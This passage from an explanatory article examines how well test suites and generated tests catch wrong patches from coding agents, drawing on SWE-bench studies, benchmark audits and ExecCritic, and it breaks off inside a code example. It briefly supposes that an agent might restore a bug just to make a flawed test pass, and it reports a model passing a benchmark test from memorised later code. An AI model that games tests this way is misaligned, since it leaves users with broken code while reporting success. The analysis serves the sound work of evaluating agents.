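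The closest thing to a direct test is in Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives*. Their system assigns a model to each relevant file, runs the changed repository, and uses the result to decide which files to revise. They removed the execution feedback and kept the rest of the system, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model:

| Benchmark | With execution feedback | Without | Loss in points |
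|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2 |
| SWE Refactor Bench (whole-repository migrations) | 31.0% | 21.5% | 9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a command-line terminal) | 51.8% | 43.6% | 8.2 |
| DevOps-Gym (building, monitoring, repairing and testing software) | 55.4% | 48.2% | 7.2 |

The loss on Verified is close to the four points that Claude Code lost when its test commands were blocked. For a model this strong, that doubles the number of unsolved issues, from 15 to 31 out of 500. On migrations, the score falls by nearly a third, but there are only 20 migration tasks. This system also relies on execution to decide which file to send a failure back to, so an ordinary agent, which sees all its files in one conversation, might lose less.

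Giving agents more tests also raises scores on long tasks, though not only through feedback. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole Python library from a written description. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code passed 40.2% of the official tests on average, and 59.4% when the agent could see the full test suite. But a visible suite also reveals which function names and behaviours the graders expect, which an agent could use without running any tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on one codebase. Leaving the tests for earlier requests in the repository raised success by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. These tests protected against regressions, but they also showed the agent which names and conventions the next request assumed.

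Feedback from a bad test can lead an agent to solve fewer tasks. *ExecCritic* (2026) used the same code-repair agent throughout and varied only the source of its tests. The agent solved 61.2% of Verified with no test, 57.3% with tests from its own base model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The average effect of good and bad tests could easily be near zero, which may partly explain why the ban made so little difference.

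The newest agents still stop working on weak evidence that their code is correct. Wang and colleagues found that 73.8% of stages in the *FeatureArc* experiment ended with a passing run of the agent's own tests. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. The experiment included no agents that worked without running code, so these figures can't show how many errors earlier runs had helped to fix. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing run passed the hidden tests. The agents almost never noticed the earlier failure and rarely retested the code that contained it.

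## What a project's existing tests miss in agents' changes

Developers wrote a project's existing tests for the code as it was before an agent changed it. If none of those tests runs the new lines, the suite passes whether the change is right or wrong.

### How much of a change the existing tests run

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (July 2026) examines 4,882 pull requests, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python, that five coding agents submitted to real projects. It leaves out pull requests that changed only comments or documentation. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no test file, so the only tests that could catch a mistake in them were those the project already had.

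To measure diff coverage, the researchers ran each project's whole suite on the version with the agent's change. If the agent had also changed tests, they undid those test changes and ran the suite again. The difference in coverage between the two runs is what the agent's tests added.

The coverage figures come only from merged pull requests in projects with at least ten agent pull requests, where the researchers managed to build the project. That left 213 pull requests from 10 Java projects and 1,664 from 34 Python projects.

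| Coverage by existing tests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that the tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Changed lines run in the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Changed files with every changed line run | 50.2% | 24.5% |
| Changed files with no changed line run | 18.5% | 54.2% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. If mistakes were spread evenly across the changed lines, existing tests would miss at least 73% of the mistakes in Python and 38% in Java, even if their inputs and assertions caught every mistake in the lines they ran.

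The gap between the languages may reflect the kind of change as much as the quality of the tests. Existing tests can't run a new function unless older code calls it, and among the pull requests that included tests, 364 of 605 in Python added a feature, compared with 17 of 64 in Java. The ten Java projects were also much smaller than the typical Java project in the full sample, so the Java figure may not hold for large projects.

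New features don't explain all of the missing coverage. Python runs a top-level function's `def` line when the file is imported, so if a pull request adds such a function and still has zero coverage, the test suite never loaded that file.

The figures for rejected pull requests and for projects that the researchers couldn't build are unknown. A project that outsiders can't build probably doesn't have a better test suite than one they can, but that is a guess.

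### Error handling

Tests miss some kinds of line far more often than others. In Java, 86.0% of the added lines inside try-catch blocks were not run by any test, including the agents' own. These blocks contain code that might fail and the code that handles the failure. For ordinary assignments, the figure was only 16.1%. In Python, the figure for try-catch lines was 81.0%, but error handling stands out less there because tests also missed 73.6% of method calls and 63.1% of assignments.

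To test what a shop's software does when its payment service times out, somebody has to cause a timeout or simulate one. Without that test, a mistake in the recovery code stays hidden until the first real outage, when the shop needs that code to work.

### What the agents' own tests added

In the pull requests where agents changed tests as well as code, the test changes raised average diff coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Coverage rose in only 23 of the 64 Java pull requests and 136 of the 605 Python ones.

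In 42.2% of these Java pull requests, the existing tests already ran every changed line, so new tests couldn't increase coverage of those lines. That was rare in Python. Of the Python pull requests without a coverage gain, 74.8% added tests that ran none of the changed lines the existing tests had missed. Reviewers therefore can't assume that new tests in a Python pull request run the new code. Some of these tests may still be useful, since a test can check a line more strictly without adding coverage.

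### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

Coverage shows which lines the tests never ran, but not whether those lines are wrong. To count wrong changes, researchers mostly compare agents' patches with the reference patches in SWE-bench.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, collected 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. A plausible patch passes all the tests run on it but may be incorrect. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all the other test files in each repository as well. They ignored tests of coding style and repeated the runs to exclude tests with unstable results.

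Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) broke a test that the reference patch passes. In one Django task, an agent had to write session data in an older format. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the code that reads the older format couldn't read what the patch wrote, and a developer test in another file failed.

These errors are the least worrying in this section. The original pull request didn't change the test files that caught them, so those files were in the repository while the agent worked. An agent could have found the failures by running the whole suite, and continuous integration would probably have caught them before a merge.

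### Generating tests that tell two patches apart

Wang, Pradel and Liu then looked for wrong patches that pass even the full suite. Their tool, PatchDiff, tries to write a test on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of calls from each test to the changed functions. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target, because developers already test it directly and probably care how it behaves.
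2. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those closest to the changed code.
3. It gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
4. It runs each surviving test 20 times per patch. A test counts only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

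PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the plausible patches. Running all the developers' tests would have missed more than four-fifths of them.

One of these patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the valid point (1, 2) crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The reference patch fixed the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the crash and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference patch correctly rejects the point, but the agent's patch accepts it. A user could carry the invalid point through a long calculation before noticing a problem.

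### Why a difference isn't always an error

Two correct programs can behave differently wherever nobody has specified what should happen. To find out how many of the differences were errors, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

In two of the four correct cases, the generated test used an input that the program was never meant to accept. In the other two, the reference patch included a change unrelated to the issue, which the agent had reasonably not made.

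The undecidable cases mostly come from gaps in the bug report. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure's canvas can't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas empty after the figure is reloaded, while the reference patch keeps it available. The only request in the report is to fix the crash. A maintainer could probably decide in a minute which behavior is correct, but neither the agent nor the researchers had a maintainer to ask.

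Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as in the SymPy case. Six fixed it for only some inputs. Two contained obvious mistakes, including a patch that tries to catch an error type it never defined. No test ran that branch, which is another example of the gap in testing error handling.

Agents' patches also differed from the reference patches more often because they did something extra (27.3% of the sample) than because they left something out (5.2%). The additions, often special cases or safety checks that nobody had asked for, accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

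Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of plausible patches are wrong. They apply the 28.6% to all the divergent patches and add 23 patches that PatchDiff missed but that failed the developers' other tests. The estimate counts every undecidable patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what counts as correct, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

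### UTBoost

A second paper, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), used generated tests to strengthen the benchmark itself. GPT-4o read each issue, picked the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests should go, and wrote the tests. If an agent's patch and the reference patch got different results on the new tests, two researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak.

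One of their cases comes from Seaborn, another plotting library. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to cope with missing data. An agent's patch contained these lines (with the error message shortened):

```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if x.shape[0] != y.shape[0]:
    raise ValueError("...")
```

The `dropna` calls delete missing values from each column separately. The benchmark's test has missing values in both columns, so the columns stay the same length and the patch passes. UTBoost added a test with missing data only in x, where the lengths differ and the program stops with an error.

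That failure is at least visible. If x has a gap in row 3 and y has one in row 7, removing the gaps separately leaves the lengths equal, so no error appears, but the values between the gaps are paired incorrectly. The function would probably fit a curve to them anyway, and the plot would look normal.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had written 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and UTBoost's new tests showed that 92 of these patches were wrong.

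Another 79 wrong patches had passed because of a bug in the program that parses the test log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and a description with the result on the next, and the parser recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Allowing for some overlap, the two groups contained 169 wrong patches. Nearly half of them had passed because of the parser bug, so a test report can be wrong even when the tests are good.

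### SWE-ABS, step by step

UTBoost asks a model for more tests and hopes that some of them are useful. The later system SWE-ABS, from the same lead author, uses a more deliberate search. Yu and colleagues applied it to Verified with GPT-5 as the model. Its first stage looks for changed code that no test runs:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes new tests that include unusual inputs.
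2. It reviews its tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy, and loosens them. For example, one test demanded an exact error message from the astronomy library Astropy. The looser version checks that the message contains the words "expected" and "found" and names the right columns.
3. A slicing program finds the lines related to the patch. Starting from the changed lines, it follows the values they use back to where the code sets them, and the values they set forward to where the code uses them. It stays within the same function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project.
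4. A coverage tool lists the related lines that no test has run yet, and the model writes tests for those.

The second stage looks for wrong code that the tests run but accept:

5. The model writes up to two wrong variants of the reference patch for each task, which must still pass the original tests. One Astropy task required a file reader to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of capitals. The variant accepts "NO" and "no", the only two forms in the tests, and rejects "No".
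6. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch. On 100 variants that people also labelled, the majority agreed with them 98% of the time.
7. If a variant that behaves differently still passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If a variant that behaves identically fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

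This is mutation testing with more realistic mutants, which resemble the incomplete fix that a hurried programmer might submit.

In the earlier Django case, the strengthened test adds a case with a password stored as a number. The 25 patches that never convert it to text now fail, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard.

Yu and colleagues ran new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The 30 agents lost 14.6 points on average.

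| Tests in use | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| First generated tests only | 190 | 10.3 |
| With coverage-guided tests added | 198 | 11.3 |
| With wrong variants added | 251 | 14.6 |

Most of the effect came from asking a strong model for more tests. Targeting uncovered lines added only eight tasks, while the wrong variants added 53. On Verified at least, agents' wrong patches seem to pass more because the tests try too few inputs or check too little than because they never reach the relevant code. In the Python pull requests, by contrast, most of the changed code never ran. The benchmark includes tests that developers wrote for each fix, while a new agent pull request often has no such tests.

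Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers examined, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but not others. Only one had an off-by-one error, a well-known mistake that programmers learn to test for.

### How far the estimates agree

UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%, and affected only 10 tasks. SWE-ABS cost more per task but far less per task strengthened, about $5 compared with $80. If UTBoost's tests came from GPT-4o, as in the original study, the comparison somewhat overstates SWE-ABS's advantage, because SWE-ABS used GPT-5, a much stronger model.

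The 11.0% from PatchDiff and the 19.8% from SWE-ABS are based on different patches, and the SWE-ABS sample includes newer agents with higher scores. The two groups also judge patches differently when the bug report doesn't specify the behaviour being tested. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues generally count a departure from the reference patch as an error unless the test depends on an incidental detail. The password case could be argued either way. By their summary, the issue asks for a different method of passing the password and does not mention numeric passwords, but an administrator who entered one in the settings would still get a crash. The 19.8% falls between the 11% that PatchDiff's inspectors could confirm as wrong and the 31% they would have reached by counting every doubtful patch as wrong, which is about where one would expect a stricter reading of the same kind of evidence to fall.

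Neither figure is a miss rate, because neither counts the wrong patches that failed the original tests. The agent that fell to fifth place passed 394 of the 500 tasks, and SWE-ABS rejected 83 of those patches. If all 106 of its failures were real errors, the original tests let through 83 of 189 wrong changes, a rough miss rate of 44%. The same calculation for PatchDiff's three agents, using the 11.0% estimate, gives about 13%.

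Some of that difference is probably a selection effect. As agents get better at passing the benchmark's tests, their changes contain fewer of the errors those tests detect, so the tests miss a larger share of the remaining errors even if the suite hasn't changed.

All these methods also use the reference patch as the oracle. If the developers' fix has a bug and the agent makes the same mistake, comparing the two patches cannot reveal it.

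### Tests that reject correct changes

Stricter tests catch more errors, but some also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that, even after two rounds of automatic loosening, the tests for 53 tasks required something specific to the reference patch. They report this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks affected and is little guide to how many correct patches would fail.

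SWE-ABS corrected the 53 tasks before calculating its main results. Keeping the original tests for those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches. The other 501 rejections come from 45 corrected tasks, at about 11 per task, compared with about eight per task elsewhere. Some corrected tests may still be too strict, or tasks with many reasonable designs may offer more ways to go wrong. It is therefore safer to read SWE-ABS as showing that between 15% and 20% of the passing patches differ from the reference patch in ways that matter.

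Human-written tests have the same fault. For its February 2026 audit of Verified, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the issue didn't ask for.
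- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One task is to make the code checker Pylint include Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name will fail before any assertion runs. A SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in one function. The agent sees the report for only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

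The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Passing an over-strict test is also suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from its memory of a later version of Django.

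In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro later that year, OpenAI separated tests that are too strict from tests that are too weak. An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of those 286 tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers judged each of the same tasks.

| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers |
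|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Most of the rest are over-strict tests, vague instructions and misleading instructions, which mainly penalize correct or reasonable solutions. So by either count, Pro's known faults cause more false alarms than misses. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

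Yet SWE-ABS strengthened the tests of 97 of 150 Pro tasks, or 65%, which is far higher than 4.1% or even 9.4%. Different criteria explain part of the gap. SWE-ABS counts a task as soon as one patch that used to pass fails a new test, while OpenAI's reviewers were looking for faults bad enough to call the task broken. SWE-ABS also sampled only from tasks that at least one agent had solved.

The search method probably matters more. When an over-strict test fails a good solution, somebody asks why, but nobody has a reason to investigate when a weak test passes a bad one. The engineers read the tests and the reference solution, and a missing input is hard to notice that way. SWE-ABS took many passing patches and kept trying new inputs until some of the patches failed. The engineers' figure of 9.4% is therefore better read as a minimum.

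False alarms of the `get_annotation` kind should also be rarer in ordinary projects than in these benchmarks. They arise because the agent can't see a test written for a different solution. In an ordinary project, the agent can read the existing tests and see which names they import. A test that checks the exact wording of an error message will still fail if the agent rewords it, but the agent can see the failure and restore the old wording.

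## Tests that agents write

When no existing test covers a bug, an agent can write one, either as a temporary script or as a permanent addition to the suite. The agent usually writes the patch too, so the test and the patch can contain the same mistake.

### When the patch and the test share a mistake

*ExecCritic* gives the example of a function that goes wrong only when it receives an empty list. The agent overlooks that condition, changes how the code handles non-empty lists, and writes a test that uses a non-empty list. The test passes, but the original bug is still there.

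That agent forgot an input. An agent can also misunderstand the task. Suppose the shop introduces discount codes, and delivery is still free "for orders of 50 or more". The shop means the amount the customer pays, but the agent uses the price before the discount:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, discount=0):
    if total >= 50:       # the shop means total - discount
        return 0
    return 5

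def test_fee_with_discount():
    assert delivery_fee(60, discount=20) == 0
```

The code charges the customer 40 when it should also charge for delivery. The agent's test runs the faulty line with an input that triggers the bug and checks the incorrect total, but it passes because the expected value comes from the same misreading as the code. If the agent wrote ten more tests, they would probably pass too.

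Suppose half of an agent's wrong patches come from misreading the task and half from slips such as a wrong operator. If the agent's tests catch 80% of the slips and none of the misreadings, they catch 40% of the wrong patches. Catching every slip would raise that only to 50%.

A second agent that reads the task separately could catch some of the first agent's misreadings. If it repeats those misreadings 60% of the time, and its tests otherwise catch 80% of errors, the share of wrong patches caught rises from 40% to 56% (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). But the second agent will also misread some tasks that the first one understood, and its tests will then reject correct patches.

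Agents are likely to misread bug reports because many are vague. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of issues lack essentials such as steps to reproduce the problem or a way to check the fix. The paper describes a Django task involving compressed files with names ending in ".Z". The issue doesn't give the name that Python's standard library uses for this kind of compression. The agent wrote its patch assuming the name was "Z", but the library uses "compress". The patch would fail a test that calls the real library, but pass one that replaces the library with a stand-in that returns "Z".

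### What is in the test files

Chen and colleagues examined 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted all 500 tasks using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent whose only tool is a command line. The standard prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves other testing decisions to the model. The other 2,000 runs used altered prompts.

| Model | Tasks where it wrote a test file | Tasks solved | Printed values per assertion |
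|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always wrote one. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that writing tests is harmful. Within a single model, test files were about as common on solved tasks as on unsolved ones, or somewhat more common. DeepSeek wrote them on 92.3% of the tasks it solved and 82.5% of those it didn't.

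The count behind GPT-5.2's 2.4% also covers only Python files with test-like names that an agent wrote out in full. It leaves out runs of the project's own tests and one-line checks typed at the command line, so the 2.4% isn't the share of tasks on which GPT-5.2 tested its work.

The last column matters more for catching errors. The five models that wrote enough files to analyse produced 44,196 statements that print a value and only 8,796 assertions. If `print(delivery_fee(50))` prints 5, the agent has to decide whether 5 is right, and the script ends normally either way. With `assert delivery_fee(50) == 0`, the agent states the expected answer in advance, and the computer checks the result against it on every run.

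Printed values are useful for understanding unfamiliar code, and most of these prints showed a concrete value such as a function's result. But when a file contains mostly prints, a run without errors may mean only that the program didn't crash. The agent has to judge for itself whether the output is correct, so if it has misread the task, it will probably misread the output as well.

Between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions the agents wrote required an exact value, depending on the model. Fewer than one in ten checked for a range, an approximate value or an expected exception. Tests of error handling often check for an exception, so the scarcity of such checks may be one reason so much of the error handling in agents' pull requests goes untested.

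Agents also ran their test files more often on tasks they failed (6.45 runs per task) than on tasks they solved (4.82), most likely because hard tasks lead to more attempts. A long record of testing is therefore no sign that a patch is correct.

### Asking for more tests, or for none

In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file per task and two others to write none.

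| Model | Instruction | Solved with standard prompt | Solved with new prompt | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93.2% of the tasks, but it solved the same number of tasks as before.

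The evidence that agents can do without test files is weaker. Both models told to write no test files solved fewer tasks, and the intervals allow for a loss of about six points. Together, the two models failed 113 tasks they had solved before and solved 91 they had failed. A fair coin tossed 204 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. There may well be a small loss, and Chen and colleagues say the comparison does not establish equal effectiveness.

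GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Models give different results even when the prompt stays the same, and each prompt ran only once per task, so these runs cannot show how many of the 54 changes were related to tests.

Models told not to write test files could still run existing tests and one-line checks, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on about 30% of the tasks anyway. Even so, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek used 33% fewer. Their solved rates were also lower, by 2.6 points for Kimi and 1.8 for DeepSeek, though the true loss could be zero or as much as about six points.

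### A test from a separate agent

*ExecCritic* (September 2026) is an attempt to get better tests by taking the job away from the agent that writes the patch. It works in four steps:

1. A test agent receives the issue and the unfixed repository, and never sees a patch. It writes a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement has to give evidence from the issue, the documentation or existing tests, and name other readings that the agent considered and rejected.
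2. A control program checks that the submission is complete and that the command selects every test the agent has named. It then runs the test on a clean copy of the unfixed code, where the test must fail. The failure has to come from the program's behaviour, so a missing library or a timeout doesn't count. The agent has five attempts.
3. The control program freezes the first test that qualifies. Neither agent can change it afterwards.
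4. A repair agent writes a patch, and the control program runs the frozen test on it. If the test passes, the program submits the patch. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output but not the test's code, and can revise the patch up to five times or submit it as it is.

If no test qualifies, the repair agent's first patch goes straight to the official grading.

Requiring the test to fail on the unfixed code removes tests that would pass whatever the agent did, but it can't establish that the expected value is right. In the original delivery bug, an order of exactly 50 returned a fee of 5. The assertion `delivery_fee(50) == 3` fails on that code and so would meet the requirement, although every correct fix would fail it too. The program could reject such a test automatically only by running it on a correct patch, which doesn't exist at this stage.

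The system worked as intended on a Django task. The patch was supposed to check the type of an argument called `real_apps`. The repair agent's first version made the check only if `real_apps` counted as true, so it skipped empty lists, which Python treats as false. The frozen test required an error for an empty list, so it failed. The agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

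In another task, the documentation tool Sphinx garbled a parameter with the type `dict(str, str)`. The repair agent first edited the wrong parser, in a different part of the project. The test output still showed the garbled text, and after two rounds of revision the agent had found and fixed the right parser, though it left the useless edit in place. Both cases were successful, and the researchers chose the Sphinx task as an illustration, so they show how a frozen test can help but not how often it does.

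### Why bad tests lower the score

The researchers tried several sources of tests on SWE-bench Verified. The repair agent was Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, used first as released and then after further training. The figures are averages over three repair runs.

| Source of the frozen test | Solved, repair agent as released | Solved, repair agent after training |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
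| Qwen as released | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen trained to write tests | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The project's developers | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model lowered the solved rate by 3.9 points from the 61.2% reached without tests, a loss of about 20 tasks out of 500. Apart from random variation between runs, this drop can happen only when a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then makes it worse. Tests that are too easy don't lower the rate, because if a wrong patch passes one, the control program submits the patch, as it would have with no test.

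The repair agent may submit a patch that fails the frozen test if it believes the test is wrong, but it can't easily judge this because it can't read the test. A human programmer would read the test before deciding.

This experiment is good evidence that the quality of a test matters, but weaker evidence that a separate agent should write it. None of the conditions had the repair agent write its own test under the same rules, including the requirement to fail on the old code and the freeze. The untrained Qwen pair were separate agents and still did worse than the repair agent alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the patches and the tests, in separate runs, the solved rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. This is encouraging for strong models, but the system with the test also had more chances to revise.

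Even two separate runs of one model have the same training and read the same vague issue, and the researchers acknowledge that both can misinterpret it in the same way.

### Training the two agents

Before training, Qwen succeeded on only 22.2% of tasks, where success meant writing a test that failed on the unfixed code and passed with the reference patch. The researchers first trained it on 5,000 recorded runs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised the success rate to 39.6%. Doubling the number of runs brought no further gain.

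They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a score determines which attempts it learns from. A test earned a positive score only if it failed on the unfixed code and passed with the reference patch. How much it earned depended on how well it told good patches from bad ones, using up to eight earlier patches that the official tests had already labelled correct or wrong. The measure was balanced accuracy:

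balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

This equals 1 minus the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. For example, a test that accepts all four correct patches but rejects only two of four wrong ones has a false alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. That earned a score of 0.2. A test with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8 earned 0.5, and a perfect one earned 1. (Tests that took the agent much longer to write than its quickest attempt earned half as much.)

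Very easy tests miss wrong patches and very strict tests reject correct ones, so a model can't easily get a high score by writing either kind. After this stage, 62.2% of tasks got a test that failed before the reference patch and passed after it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without this training. The trained agent, which had learned only from Python projects, did about as well in Rust, at 66.7%, but succeeded on only 2.4% of Java tasks.

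The researchers trained the repair agent separately. During training, it received feedback from one of the developers' tests but could not see the test's code. The reward was highest when it solved a task on the first attempt. This training alone raised the share of tasks it solved without a test from 61.2% to 68.3%.

Together, the trained agents solved 72.6%, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent. Of that gain, 7.1 points come from training the repair agent and only 4.3 from the frozen tests.

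Even the 4.3-point gain comes from comparing systems that use different amounts of compute. The agent without a test stops after its first patch, while the full system also runs a test agent for up to 60 turns per task and allows five rounds of revision. A fair comparison would give the repair agent the same extra compute without a frozen test, perhaps to reread its patch or to write several and choose one. *ExecCritic* includes no such comparison and acknowledges that the gain is not compute-matched. The extra repair work was modest, averaging 13 additional turns in the 120 runs that needed revision, but this excludes the compute used to write the tests.

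The comparisons between sources of tests are fairer because all of those systems write a test and allow revisions. The gap between 57.3% and 65.3% is therefore the more trustworthy result, even though GPT-5.6 Sol is a much larger and more expensive test writer than Qwen.

### How close agents' tests come to developers' tests

The same experiments allow a rough comparison with human tests. On Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's solved rate rose by 4.2 points with its own tests and by 8.2 points with tests from the project's developers. With Qwen as the repair agent, the gains were 4.1 and 8.2 points. By this measure, a strong model's tests help about half as much as the developers' tests.

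The comparison favours the developers because their tests also grade the patch, so feedback from them reveals details that no other test writer could know, such as the exact form of an expected output. An experienced programmer who wrote a test from the issue alone would probably also fall short of 8.2 points. The best agents' tests may therefore not be far behind human ones on small, well-described Python bugs.

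On SWE-Bench Pro, the generated tests raised GPT-5.6 Sol's solved rate by only 0.7 points, from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the developers' tests raised it by 11.8 points. The researchers suggest that Pro tasks involve more behaviours than one test can cover. Pro tasks have a median of three fail-to-pass tests and a mean of over 14, compared with a median of one and a mean of three on Verified. The test agent writes a test for a single coherent behaviour, and once that test passes, the control program submits the patch whether or not the other behaviours work.

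Differences in difficulty and issue quality could also contribute. The result is still awkward, because long tasks with many requirements are where an agent most needs to detect its mistakes.

### Tests that stay in the suite

A mistake in a permanent test continues to affect the project, unlike one in a temporary script that is soon deleted. If the agent that misread the discount rule adds its test to the suite, the test will fail when another agent corrects the code, and that agent may restore the bug to make the test pass.

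Agents already write a noticeable share of permanent tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Of the commits that agents wrote or co-wrote, 23% added or changed a test file, compared with 13% of other commits. Agents wrote or co-wrote 7% of all commits that added or changed test files, and 17% in repositories created that year.

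One common weakness is an expected value that the agent copied from the program's own output, like the fee of 5 in the earlier mutation testing example. Such a test can be worthwhile for code that has worked for years, because it will fail if a later change alters the result, but it can't show that code the agent just wrote is correct.

If an agent copies a test's expected value from the output of its new code, running the test on the old code doesn't expose the problem. For example, the correct fee might be 0, while the old function returned 5 and the new version returns 3. A test that expects 3 fails before the change and passes after it, just as a good test would. A reviewer therefore has to check that the expected value came from a rule, a specification or a hand calculation rather than the program's output. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of agents' assertions check for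 exact values, but their categories don't show how many of those values were copied.

Permanent tests also have to give the same result every time. Hora and Robbes point to earlier studies in which tests written by language models sometimes lacked assertions or gave different results on the same code. An agent that runs a new test once and sees it pass is unlikely to notice that its results vary. If a test fails at random 5% of the time, the agent would need about 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

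### Mocks

A mock is an object that stands in for a real component, such as a payment service or a database, during a test. Programmers use mocks because the real component may be slow, expensive or impossible to run on a test machine. The person or agent who writes the test also decides how the mock behaves. If they are wrong about the real component, the code and the mock can contain the same mistake, so the test passes but the code fails in use. In the ".Z" example, a test with a mock that returned "Z" would have passed because the mock repeated the agent's guess.

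A well-designed mock can also catch errors that nothing else in the test would. This is a Python version of an example from Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*. The function should try a payment up to three times and stop as soon as the bank accepts it:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

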